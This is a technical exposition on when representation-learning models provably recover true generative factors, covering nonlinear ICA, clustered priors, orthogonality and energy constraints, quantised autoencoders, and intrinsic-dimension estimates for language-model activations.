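*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem that much later work builds on. The theorem assumes that every picture comes with an extra observed variable u, such as a class label, the time of recording or a matching sound. The factors must be independent once u is known, and u must change their distributions.

To see why this helps, suppose that the white squares come in two labelled batches. Position and width both have variance 1 in batch A, but in batch B position has variance 4 and width still has variance 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the latents become the scaled sum and difference of the factors. These are uncorrelated in batch A but have a correlation of 0.6 in batch B. The rotated code breaks the requirement that the latents be independent within each batch, so a model that fits both batches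 can't use it.

The theorem covers factors whose densities belong to the exponential family, which includes normal and gamma distributions. Each density depends on k functions of the factor, called sufficient statistics. A normal distribution with free mean and variance has two, z and z², so k = 2. For d factors, the proof needs dk + 1 labels that change the distributions in different enough ways, so five factors with k = 2 require 11 labels.

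The main step is a subtraction. For each label, the log-probability of a picture is the log-density of its factors plus a term for how much g stretches space at that point. The stretching term doesn't depend on the label, so it cancels when we subtract one label's equation from another's. What remains is linear in the statistics, and with enough labels we can solve for them:

T(z) = A·T(ẑ) + c

Here T lists the statistics of all the factors or latents, ẑ is the learned code, A is a constant matrix, and c is a constant vector. If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, A can't mix different factors.

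*I Don't Need u* (Willetts and Paige, 2021) lists what a VAE would need for this guarantee to apply: an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, unlimited data, and training that finds the global optimum. No real model meets all four conditions. The original theorem also assumed that d was known and that the model had d latents, which makes A square.

### Dropping the requirement to know d

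Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, extended the theorem to models with more latents than factors. Their matrix A has dk rows and mk columns. For factors and latents that follow bell curves within each label, they showed that almost all of A must be zero:

1. The equation writes each factor zᵢ as a sum of terms in ẑⱼ and ẑⱼ². It also writes zᵢ² as another sum of such terms.
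2. Squaring the first sum would produce fourth powers of the latents, which the second doesn't contain. The first sum therefore has no squared terms.
3. If two latents appeared in the first sum, squaring it would produce their product, which the second sum doesn't contain either. Each factor therefore depends on just one latent, as zᵢ = aẑⱼ + b.
4. Two factors can't share a latent, because A has full rank.

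The surplus latents have the same distribution for every label and can hold only noise. They can't hold copies of the factors, because the model requires all its latents to be independent given the label. The result is full disentanglement, apart from the noise in the surplus latents, and it doesn't require knowing d, the number of factors.

Sorrenson and colleagues make a one-to-one decoder possible by assuming that the generating process has extra noise variables, enough to fill every dimension that the factors leave empty. Their model is a normalising flow, which is invertible and has as many latents as there are numbers in each data point. The spare latents can represent the noise variables, so the decoder can be one-to-one.

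This method finds the number of factors that the label affects. If the squares' widths had the same distribution in every batch, width would count as noise under the theorem, although anyone looking at the pictures would call it a factor.

*Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change* (2023) applies the same argument to causal models. It notes that most related results assume the number of latent variables is known in advance, and that this assumption is unnecessary when the noise comes from a two-parameter exponential family.

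### Ten latents for two factors

Sorrenson and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two factors and five labels. Each label had its own cluster, with means drawn between −5 and 5 and variances between 0.5 and 3. They added eight dimensions of faint noise and mixed all ten with a random invertible network. Their flow, GIN, preserves volume, so it can't shrink or inflate the whole code, and the standard deviation of each latent indicates how much that latent matters.

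With 100,000 points, only two of GIN's ten latents were important, and these matched the true factors. With 10,000 points, GIN recovered one factor well but split the other between two latents, so three latents looked important. One of the two described the split factor mainly for the lower two clusters, and the other described it for the rest.

Sorrenson and colleagues attribute the splitting to gaps between clusters. When few points lie between two clusters, there is little evidence that both share the same factor. More data fills the gaps if they aren't too wide. Too low a learning rate also caused splitting, even though the theorem's assumptions held. The theorem describes the best solution with unlimited data, which a real training run may not reach.

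The label requirement turned out to be stricter than necessary. It requires five labels for two factors with k = 2, but GIN gave essentially the same results with three.

They then trained GIN on 240,000 handwritten digits, using the ten digit classes as labels. With ten labels, the theory guarantees recovery of at most four factors, and handwriting almost certainly has more. Of the 784 latents, 22 visibly changed the digits. Eight changed properties of all digits, such as slant and line thickness, and 14 changed local details, such as the lower right stroke of a 2. Some latents still mixed properties, including width and slant. Nobody knows the true number of factors in handwriting, so the count of 22 can't be checked, but the sharp drop after the 22nd latent does match the theory's prediction.

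### Clusters without labels

A mixture of several Gaussians can largely replace labels, even if nobody records which Gaussian each picture came from. Willetts and Paige found in experiments that models with clustered latents learn similar codes on different runs. Kivva and colleagues then supplied a theory, assuming that the latents follow a Gaussian mixture with any number of clusters and that the decoder is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.

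Under these assumptions, the pictures determine the distribution of the factors up to an invertible linear mix and a shift. We can remove the mixing if the factors are also independent within each cluster and, for at least one pair of clusters, the ratio of variances is different for every factor. The two earlier batches qualify, because the variance of position rises fourfold and the variance of width stays the same. If both had risen fourfold, we could rotate the code without creating any correlation in either batch.

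A standard VAE prior has only one cluster, so it can't meet the second condition. Kivva and colleagues show that a VAE with this prior and a one-to-one ReLU decoder is identifiable only up to a rotation.

The decoder also can't fold the latent space over itself. Suppose a decoder outputs the absolute value of a single latent, whose values form equally common clusters of the same width centred on −2, −1 and 3. Moving the middle cluster from −1 to 1 leaves the output unchanged, but no stretching or shifting turns the first set of clusters into the second. The weakest version of the theorem allows some folding, but it doesn't allow a positive share of pictures to have infinitely many codes each. A decoder that ignores a spare latent violates even this condition, because every picture then has infinitely many codes.

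Kivva and colleagues checked the theory in 50 small simulations, and the true parameters were the unique best fit every time. On MNIST, they trained a clustered VAE ten times and compared the codes between runs. Correlations averaged about 0.7 on a strict score and 0.91 to 0.94 on a more lenient one. These scores measure only how similar the codes are across runs, and every run could learn the same entangled code.

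Exact recovery may not be possible when a model must also learn the latent distribution. Cui and Xu (2026) prove in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere in this setting, because slightly different parameters can produce identical data. But the remaining ambiguity is small when there are many observed variables, and it need not prevent consistent estimation.

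### Factors that change the picture in perpendicular directions

Some theorems use neither labels nor clusters, and instead restrict how the factors affect the picture. Gresele and colleagues proposed one such restriction in 2021, under the name independent mechanism analysis. The pixel changes caused by different factors must be perpendicular at every setting of the factors:

(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

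According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), earlier work ruled out particular false solutions for independent factors, and later papers proved full recovery for narrow classes of functions. The 2026 paper allows more general functions and dependent factors.

As with the ball on a field, perpendicular changes alone aren't enough to identify the white square's true factors. If its height is fixed and its width varies, the square can be described by the positions of its left and right edges or by its position and width, and both pairs produce perpendicular changes. Moving either edge changes only the pixels on that side. Sliding the square to the right removes light on the left and adds it on the right, while widening it adds light on both sides, so the products of these changes on the left and right cancel.

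Simon and colleagues therefore add a condition on the factors as a whole, in one of two forms:

- **Independent factors:** the factors are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.
- **All combinations:** each factor has a bounded range, and it can take any value in that range whatever the values of the others.

Either form favours position and width over the edges, since the left edge limits where the right edge can be. The all-combinations form allows correlated factors. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated in nature, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. If one factor strictly determined another, some combinations could never occur and the condition would fail.

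The all-combinations condition also means that where the ball can go determines whether its Cartesian or polar coordinates count as the "true" factors. On a rectangular field, every combination of the Cartesian coordinates is possible, but the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so the theorem selects the Cartesian pair. On the bend of a running track, the ball can be at any distance within the track's width at any angle of the bend, so the theorem would select distance and angle.

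### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow for conformal maps, which preserve angles and stretch space equally in all directions at each point. Suppose the true factors and the learned latents are both uniform on a unit cube.

1. The map h from factors to latents is also conformal, since it combines one conformal map with the inverse of another.
2. It carries a uniform distribution to a uniform distribution, so it doesn't change volumes.
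3. A map that stretches equally in all directions without changing volumes doesn't stretch at all. It can only rotate, reflect or shift.
4. The only such moves that take the cube to itself swap or flip its axes, so each latent holds one factor.

For other independent distributions, a rotation may remain after the third step, but the condition on Gaussian factors rules it out. Dependent factors need a different argument, because h may then change volumes. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem limits conformal maps to shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions, which turn space inside out around a point. An inversion can't map a box onto itself, so if the box is known, only its symmetries remain, as before.

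General perpendicular maps can stretch differently in different directions, so Simon and colleagues work from the boundary instead. They show that h takes faces of the box to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, where all factors but one are at an extreme, h can't mix the axes. The remaining problem is to extend this conclusion to the interior.

They do so by also assuming that if the axes of two models don't turn relative to each other when any one factor varies alone near a corner, they don't turn when several factors vary together. This excludes, for example, a turn whose angle is the product of the distances that two factors have moved from the corner. The functions are also real-analytic, so their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere, and the conclusion extends from the corner to the whole box.

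Simon and colleagues defend the extra assumption as part of what it means for factors to be separate, since an effect that appears only when two factors vary together would belong to neither. That definition is reasonable, but the general proof depends on the assumption, which would be hard to check on a real dataset and is much less intuitive than "perpendicular changes".

### Testing the orthogonality condition

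Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, 30 for each set-up, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Half the flows had an extra penalty, the sum of the logs of the lengths of the decoder's direction vectors minus the log of the volume they span. The penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular and 0.14 for two directions 60 degrees apart.

All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. For six independent factors, the average scores were:

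| Model | MCC | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The VAEs fall in between, as we would expect if their diagonal noise only indirectly encourages perpendicular directions. Results were about as good with dependent factors as with independent ones, which supports the claim that independence isn't essential.

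These tests were favourable to the theory because the data were built to have perpendicular factors. Recovery got worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training runs in which the latent region folded onto itself, and they used some knowledge of the region's boundary to reduce this. Their method also calculates every direction vector at every training step, which requires too much computation for images.

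None of the flows had a spare dimension. The penalty would be undefined with an unused dimension, because a latent that changes nothing has a direction vector of length zero, and both terms would then contain the log of zero.

### Does this overturn the impossibility theorem?

Recovering factors without labels or independence is a real advance. Simon and colleagues say their result directly challenges the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. That theorem allows arbitrary generating processes, and its entangled alternatives generally don't have perpendicular effects. The orthogonality assumption rules out those alternatives, so it is an inductive bias of the kind Locatello and colleagues asked for.

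So the practical question is how often real factors have perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues avoid it to some extent by treating orthogonality as the definition of a meaningful factor. But some ordinary factors fail the test. Let the white square's brightness b vary along with its width s, so that the picture is x = bφ(s), where φ(s) is the picture at full brightness. The dot product of the two effects is

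(∂x/∂b) · (∂x/∂s) = (b/2) · d(φ·φ)/ds

This is positive because a wider square lights up more pixels. Brightness and width can take any combination of values, but their effects are never perpendicular, so a model with the penalty would have to use other latents. These could be width and the picture's overall strength (the length of x as a vector), whose effects are perpendicular, but overall strength mixes brightness with width.

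### Factors defined by which pixels they affect

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors entirely by how they act on the data, so their theorems hold for almost any distribution of the factors. They offer several versions of the condition:

- **Type D:** different factors affect separate sets of pixels.
- **Type M:** the sets may overlap, but neither contains the other.
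- **Type S:** describing the picture by its true factors gives the fewest links between latents and pixels, and any mixture of factors gives more.
- **Type H:** factors don't interact beyond a certain order. In the simplest case, the picture is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor.

The model recovers the factors if the learned latents meet the same condition as the true factors and some technical requirements hold. A factor may occupy a block of latents, provided it can't be divided into smaller parts that meet the condition by themselves.

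Shadows, reflections and objects that partly hide one another violate Type D. Type S allows more overlap, and when each factor is a single number, it can fail only if factors share more than half of the pixels they affect. But searching for the code with the fewest links is intractable, so Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a substitute penalty on pixels that respond to several blocks. The penalty worked well when the overlap was small, but runs got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

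The white square shows that different assumptions can lead to different factors for the same images. With its height fixed, its left and right edges affect separate pixels and so satisfy Type D, but its position and width affect exactly the same pixels and so do not. Leaving aside technicalities about smoothness, a model trained under Type D should learn the edges, while one trained under orthogonality and the all-combinations condition should learn position and width. Both theorems are correct, but they rely on different definitions of a factor, and we can't tell from the images which definition is right.

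Matthes and colleagues also say that orthogonality without assumptions about the factors' distribution leaves a linear mix undetermined. This is consistent with Simon and colleagues, whose requirement that all combinations of factors occur is an assumption about the distribution, since it fixes the shape of the distribution's range.

The mechanistic theorems don't allow for spare dimensions either. They require the generating process and the decoder to be locally invertible, so the two must have the same total number of dimensions. The number of blocks must also match the number of factors. For most of the types, a model with too few blocks can still recover groups of factors, but the theorems don't cover a model with too many.

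### Finding the number of factors from the data

GIN finds d by checking which latents respond to the labels. Another approach uses anchor features, measurements that depend on only one factor. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) assumes that each factor has at least two anchors, whose responses to it differ only by a scaling. Both the anchors and the number of factors can then be identified from the correlations between measurements, and the model recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The anchor assumption seems plausible for data such as questionnaires, where two questions may measure the same trait, but less so for images, because raw pixels rarely depend on only one factor.

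Without such help, even linear models can produce factors that don't exist. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) warns that a model with one factor too many may fill the extra slot with a spurious factor instead of leaving it empty. Suppose one measurement has noise of variance 1. The model can also describe this as noise of variance 0.7 plus a "factor" of variance 0.3 that affects nothing else. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so improving the fit can't remove the spurious factor.

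| Assumption | What the theorem recovers | Does it need m = d? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or time change the factors' distributions (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Each factor, up to order and its own transformation | Yes |
| The same, with bell curves within each label and noise in the remaining dimensions (Sorrenson and colleagues) | Each factor that the label affects, up to order, scale and shift | No; spare latents hold noise |
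| Clustered factors and a piecewise-linear decoder (Kivva and colleagues) | Factors up to a linear mix, or up to order, scale and shift if the clusters' variances differ suitably | Yes |
| Perpendicular effects, with independent factors or all combinations possible (Simon and colleagues) | Each factor, up to order and its own transformation | Yes |
| Factors act on the data separately, Types D, M, S and H (Matthes and colleagues) | One block of latents for each factor | Yes; too few blocks can give merged factors |
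| Each factor is the only one shared by some group of pixels (Zheng and Zhang) | Each factor, up to order and its own transformation | Yes, though there can be any larger number of pixels |
| At least two anchor features for each factor (*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*) | Each factor, up to order and its own transformation | No; the correlations reveal d |

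## Which training pressures separate factors when there are spare dimensions?

Several training pressures make models with spare dimensions separate the factors better. Most favour modularity, meaning that each latent depends on one factor, but still let several latents encode the same factor. Pressures that also favour compactness, meaning that fewer latents encode each factor, tend to need stronger assumptions about the data or extra information such as pairs of related pictures. All of these pressures have drawbacks, and some fail when certain combinations of factors never occur.

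### Non-negative neurons with an energy cost

Biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that imposing both constraints on an artificial network can separate factors. The constraints kept every neuron's activity at zero or above and penalised squared activity and squared weights.

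If a factor can be negative, the neuron that encodes it needs an offset to stay non-negative, and the offset uses energy. A neuron that mixes two independent factors needs a larger offset, because both factors sometimes reach their lowest values together.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Let the square's position p and width s be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The penalty is the mean squared activity, summed over the neurons.

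- **Separate:** the neurons are p + 1 and s + 1. Each factor has a variance of 1/3 and each offset adds 1² = 1, so the cost is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 8/3.
- **Mixed at 45 degrees:** the neurons are (p + s)/√2 + √2 and (p − s)/√2 + √2. The variances are still 1/3, but each offset now adds 2, so the cost is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

The separate code incurs a much smaller penalty, but it doesn't have to be compact. We can replace neuron p + 1 with four copies at half strength. Each copy incurs a quarter of the original penalty, so the total stays the same. The decoder can read each copy with a weight of 1/2, which also leaves the total squared weight unchanged. Whittington and colleagues point this out, but they suggest that training may still favour fewer copies because fewer weights then have to align.

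### How spare neurons can remove the preference

The calculation was for affine neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset. Spare neurons allow a more efficient code. One neuron can hold the positive half of p, max(p, 0), and another the negative half, max(−p, 0). Neither needs an offset, and the decoder recovers p by subtracting the second from the first.

Four such neurons encode both factors with a total energy of E[p²] + E[s²] = 2/3. Four neurons that encode the two halves of (p + s)/√2 and of (p − s)/√2 use the same energy, because rotating the factors doesn't change their total variance. Minimising energy therefore no longer favours separation.

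Whittington and colleagues published the mixed version of this code in a correction to their paper. Jacob Zavatone-Veth had found an error in the proof of their second theorem, which covers data that mix the factors linearly. The corrected theorem applies only to codes that are affine in the factors.

Their comparison is also fairer to the affine code because it allows both codes the same total squared read-out weight. Splitting each direction into halves doubles that weight from 2 to 4. If the separate affine code may also use a weight of 4, its cost falls from 8/3 to 4/3, which is still twice the rectified code's cost of 2/3. They proved that no non-negative code with the same read-out weight can have a cost below 2/3.

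With only two neurons for two factors, an exact linear read-out requires both neurons to be affine functions of the factors, and the theorem's conclusion that separation is favored holds. The rectified codes require spare neurons.

Splitting a factor into halves can be the cheapest option even when there is nothing to mix it with. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, studied a non-negative code for one variable with a linear read-out. For a variable b that is never negative but often zero, they found that a single type of neuron is best only if

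P(b = 0) > (E[b])² / E[b²]

Suppose b is the square's brightness, which is zero in a share q of the pictures and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then 3(1 − q)/4, so a single type of neuron uses the least energy only if the square is invisible in more than 3/7 of the pictures (about 43%). Otherwise, the code that uses the least energy has one type of neuron that responds to bright squares and another that responds to dark ones. The energy penalty therefore discourages representing a factor with a single neuron when that factor is rarely zero.

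Whittington and colleagues' trained networks did better than the corrected theorem guarantees. The networks had more dimensions than the six independent factors, with 188 hidden units in a one-layer supervised network and ten latents in the autoencoders. They separated the factors when all the constraints were present and mixed them when any one was missing. Deep autoencoders also separated factors that had been mixed nonlinearly. On Shapes3D, a VAE with ten latents generally scored higher on MIG than any β-VAE they trained. The theorem cannot explain the nonlinear cases, and Whittington and colleagues describe their evidence there as empirical.

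### Why range matters more than independence

Independence helped in the calculation only because it guarantees that p and s sometimes reach −1 together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into an exact condition for affine codes with more neurons than factors.

Suppose the factors remain uncorrelated and each still ranges from −1 to 1, but the corners of their joint range are missing, so that |p| + |s| never exceeds some number c. The separate neurons still need offsets of 1, whose squares add up to 2. The mixed neurons now need offsets of only c/√2, whose squares add up to c². Mixing therefore gives the smaller sum whenever c is below √2, or about 1.41.

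The general condition is that, for factors shifted to have a mean of zero, every choice of weights w that isn't all on one factor must satisfy

(min w·z)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[zᵢzⱼ] > Σᵢ (wᵢ min zᵢ)²

The minimum is taken over the dataset, and each factor's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The first term is the squared offset of a mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared offsets of separate neurons. If the inequality fails for even one choice of weights, the optimal code mixes at least some factors. The strength of the weight penalty does not affect this result.

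Correlated factors can still end up in separate neurons, as long as extreme combinations of their values occur. In one simulation, a network had to output its position and its displacement from a reward. The rewards were placed at random in some rooms and always in one of two places in the rest. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, the network kept position and displacement in separate neurons until every room had fixed rewards.

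The condition can depend on a single data point. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which removing one point changed the best code from modular to mixed. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they let the model give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare points.

They also tested the idea in nonlinear networks, including an autoencoder with quantised latents trained on Isaac3D, a set of realistic images of a robot arm. They cut off corners of the factors' joint range, added correlations that preserved the range, or removed data from the middle. For the same amount of statistical dependence, removing corners reduced modularity the most. This matters in practice for natural data, where some combinations of properties may never appear.

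The 2024 theory assumes that factors change the data in perpendicular directions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extended the condition to any linear mix of the factors. If two factors change the data in similar ways, as brightness and width do for the white square, the weight penalty pushes their encodings together. This can mix factors that would otherwise stay separate or, in some datasets, separate factors that would otherwise mix. When the new condition holds, the theorem guarantees that each neuron depends on at most one factor and that every factor has at least one neuron, but it doesn't limit how many neurons can encode the same factor.

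### Sparse priors

A sparse prior assumes that, for any one picture, most latents are close to zero. In 2019, Mathieu and colleagues illustrated such a prior for two latents as a cross, with nearly every code lying along one axis or the other. Rotating the cross by 45 degrees gives an X, so this prior, unlike a round Gaussian prior, can distinguish the latent axes from rotated ones.

They warn that the prior isn't enough if the encoder's noise level is wrong. Too little noise turns the code into a lookup table in which similar pictures can be far apart, while too much leaves the code with little information about the picture. They propose a training objective that controls the noise and the match with the prior separately, which adds another setting to tune.

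A sparse prior also favours the right axes only if the factors themselves are sparse. A simple stand-in for the prior is a penalty on the latents' absolute values. These are its average values for two independent factors:

| Distribution of each factor | Separate latents | Mixed at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Zero in 90% of pictures, otherwise uniform | 0.10 | 0.14 |

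For the uniform factors, the penalty slightly favours mixing. Consistent with this calculation, Whittington and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty didn't separate their six uniform factors but did separate six categories of which only one could be present at a time. A sparse prior suits the white square badly because the square always has a position and a width. It would better suit a collection of objects that are usually absent, and sparse autoencoders for large models rely on a similar assumption about features.

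Unlike the squared energy cost, the sparsity penalty discourages copies. Replacing a latent with four half-strength copies doubles the total absolute activity but leaves the total squared read-out weight unchanged. The sparsity penalty can therefore favour both modularity and compactness, but only for some kinds of data.

### Latents with only a few possible values

In 2023, Hsu and colleagues trained a quantised autoencoder, which rounds each latent to the nearest of ten learned values, so every code is a point on a grid. The same values appear in many different codes, and decoding is simpler if each value always means the same thing. They also used unusually strong weight decay, which favours simple mappings.

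Every model had twice as many latents as there were factors, with 12 for Shapes3D and 18 for Isaac3D. The scores are averages over four image datasets, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Modularity | Compactness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Non-negative autoencoder with energy cost | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
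| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The non-negative method improved on the ordinary autoencoder but did slightly worse than the β-VAE. (Whittington and Dorrell helped write both papers, so the test wasn't independent.) Quantisation raised modularity the most but produced a less compact code than the VAEs did.

On Shapes3D the quantised model scored 0.95 for modularity and 0.55 for compactness. That compactness is only slightly higher than the 0.45 a model would score if all 12 latents were active and each factor had two equally informative latents.

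Twelve latents with ten values each give the grid a trillion possible codes, far more than the 480,000 pictures in Shapes3D. Simplicity therefore probably matters more than limited capacity in separating the factors. Removing the strong weight decay cut average modularity from 0.76 to 0.63, and making all the latents share one set of values cut it to 0.68. Hsu and colleagues say that, beyond intuitions like these, they don't understand why the method works so well.

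The method can make some information harder to read. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm, modularity rose from 0.37 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.61 with the method, but explicitness fell from 0.72 to 0.63. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may favor their method, because the true factors take a limited set of values and the images have almost no noise. The grid resembles the process that made these data, but it may not resemble the process behind data with continuous factors.

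Tuning is another drawback. Hsu and colleagues searched for the best regularisation strength separately for every method and dataset, which can't be done without labels. The β-VAE has the same problem, and Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, found that β values below 1 sometimes gave better disentanglement than larger ones. Their model instead learns the weight during training, and was consistently among the best two of the VAEs they compared.

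### Combining three pressures

A single pressure may leave several kinds of entangled code available, so combining pressures could rule out more of them. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, combined three:

- **Quantised latents** restrict the code to a grid.
- **An independence penalty** acts on how the encoder spreads pictures over that grid.
- **A penalty on interactions** acts on the decoder. It discourages one latent from changing the effect of another.

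The third penalty uses the mixed second derivatives of the picture x with respect to pairs of latents, ∂²x/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. These derivatives are zero if the picture is a sum of separate contributions from each latent. They aren't zero for a square whose picture is its brightness times a shape that depends on its width, so the penalty applies even when the latents match the true factors, brightness and width.

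Combining the three existing techniques unchanged brought little benefit. One problem was that the model could reduce the interaction penalty without changing what the latents meant. For example, multiplying a latent by ten shrinks every mixed derivative involving it tenfold. Tripod prevents this by rescaling the derivatives by the spread of each latent and dividing by the total of all the second derivatives. It also fixes the grid's values in advance, so training needs no extra terms to learn them, and uses a smoothed estimate of dependence that works for an encoder without noise.

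On the 2023 study's four datasets, Tripod averaged 0.78 for modularity, 0.59 for compactness and 0.90 for explicitness. It beat every version with one of its three parts removed. Compared with the quantised autoencoder's 2023 scores, modularity rose by only 0.02 but compactness rose by 0.09. The DCI scores rose in the same pattern, by 0.05 and 0.10. The two papers trained their models separately, so small differences may not mean much.

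A larger gain in compactness would make sense because two copies of a factor depend on each other completely, so the independence penalty discourages them. The interaction penalty can also discourage copies. For example, if a decoder averages two copies of position, each copy changes the effect of the other wherever the image depends nonlinearly on position. But a code can still split a factor into independent coarse and fine parts, and a compactness of 0.59 is far from one latent per factor. Tripod is also harder to tune because it has two penalty weights to set.

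### Pairs of pictures

Weak supervision gives the model some information about the factors without labelling them all. Many successful methods use it, for example through paired observations that share some factors (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026, *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*).

Suppose each training pair shows two white squares that differ in position or in width, but not both. Nobody tells the model which one changed. A simple rule would be that the two codes in a pair may differ in only one latent. Several of the codes that cause trouble elsewhere break this rule:

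- In the edge code, sliding the square changes both latents.
- In (p, p, s), sliding the square changes both copies of the position.
- In (p, s, p + s/2), any change affects two latents.
- If one latent holds the coarse position and another the fine position, some moves change both, just as going from 19 to 20 changes both digits.

The code (p, s, 0) passes this strict rule, so the rule favours both modularity and compactness and leaves the spare latent empty. If the rule allowed a group of latents to change together, codes that copy a factor or split it across several latents would also pass, and the rule would favour only modularity. A code that packs position and width into one latent passes even the strict rule, because exactly one latent always changes, even though it doesn't separate them. A continuous encoder can't pack two continuous factors into one latent without losing information,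 but it could pack factors that take only a few discrete values.

The robot experiments by Dittadi and colleagues suggest that training on pairs helps a good deal even with many spare latents, although most of the models trained on pairs fell short of near-perfect modularity. The method also requires finding or creating suitable pairs, which is easy in a simulator but hard with unrelated photographs.

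### Labels and correlated factors

Labels make it possible to assign a particular latent to a particular factor. But if two factors are correlated, such as people's height and weight, the latents that match them perfectly can't also be uncorrelated with each other.

Łazęcka and Szczurek measured how much this conflict weakens the match between latents and factors, for linear transformations of a code. They compared latents that only have to match their own factors as well as possible, latents that must also be uncorrelated with one another, and latents that must each be uncorrelated with every factor but their own. They proved that the match is strongest in the first case and weakest in the last.

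For two factors that the code contains in full, their formulas give the following correlations between each latent and its own factor:

| Correlation between the factors | No extra constraint | Latents uncorrelated with each other | Each latent uncorrelated with the other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

When height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, forcing the height latent to be independent of weight leaves it only loosely related to height. Penalties that push latents towards independence can therefore damage a code that already matches the factors. The energy penalty on non-negative neurons is less prone to this problem because it can keep correlated factors separate as long as their extreme combinations occur.

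Labels alone don't stop the spare latents from mixing factors or duplicating the labelled ones. Łazęcka and Szczurek's statistical model, for example, includes additional latents with no labels. The result is closest to the lenient subset reading of disentanglement, except that here we know which latents belong to the subset, because they are the labelled ones.

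## Do large models really have more dimensions than factors?

Whether a large model has spare dimensions depends on what we count as a factor. Near any one photograph or text, the data seem to vary in only a few dozen independent directions, perhaps a few hundred, while a layer of a large network has thousands of dimensions. But such a network may be able to represent millions of different things, from the Golden Gate Bridge to bugs in code, which is more than the number of dimensions in any layer.

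### How many directions the data vary in

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe movement along the surface where the data lie. The white-square pictures have 4,096 pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension is two. Nobody knows the process that generates photographs or text, so researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points.

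A popular estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. On a line, the second neighbour is often much further away than the first. In a high-dimensional space there is so much more room slightly further out that the two distances are nearly equal. If μᵢ is the ratio of the two distances for point i, the estimate from n points is

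n / Σᵢ log μᵢ

An average log ratio of 0.05, which puts the second neighbour about 5% further away than the first, gives a dimension of 20.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used a related method on ImageNet's photographs. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied both methods to the activations of six small language models. The table gives each model's highest estimates from any layer after the first embedding.

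| Data | Numbers per item | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 26–43 |
| GPT-2 (124M) activations | 768 | 19–23 |
| OPT-125M activations | 768 | 20–25 |
| Pythia-160M activations | 768 | 22–27 |
| GPT-2 XL activations | 1,600 | 20–27 |
| OPT-1.3B activations | 2,048 | 21–29 |
| Pythia-1B activations | 2,048 | 22–30 |

The estimates barely change when the width nearly triples. This suggests that the extra width is spare, but Mabrok had only about 1,800 activation vectors per layer, and with so few the estimator might return similar numbers for surfaces of quite different dimensions. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many points, so the nearest neighbours in such a small sample aren't close.

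Larger samples and wider models give broadly similar results. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 10,000 text sequences at a time on models more than 3,500 dimensions wide, and found intrinsic dimensions orders of magnitude smaller than the width.

### How far to trust the estimates

Estimators based on neighbour distances are known to underestimate intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

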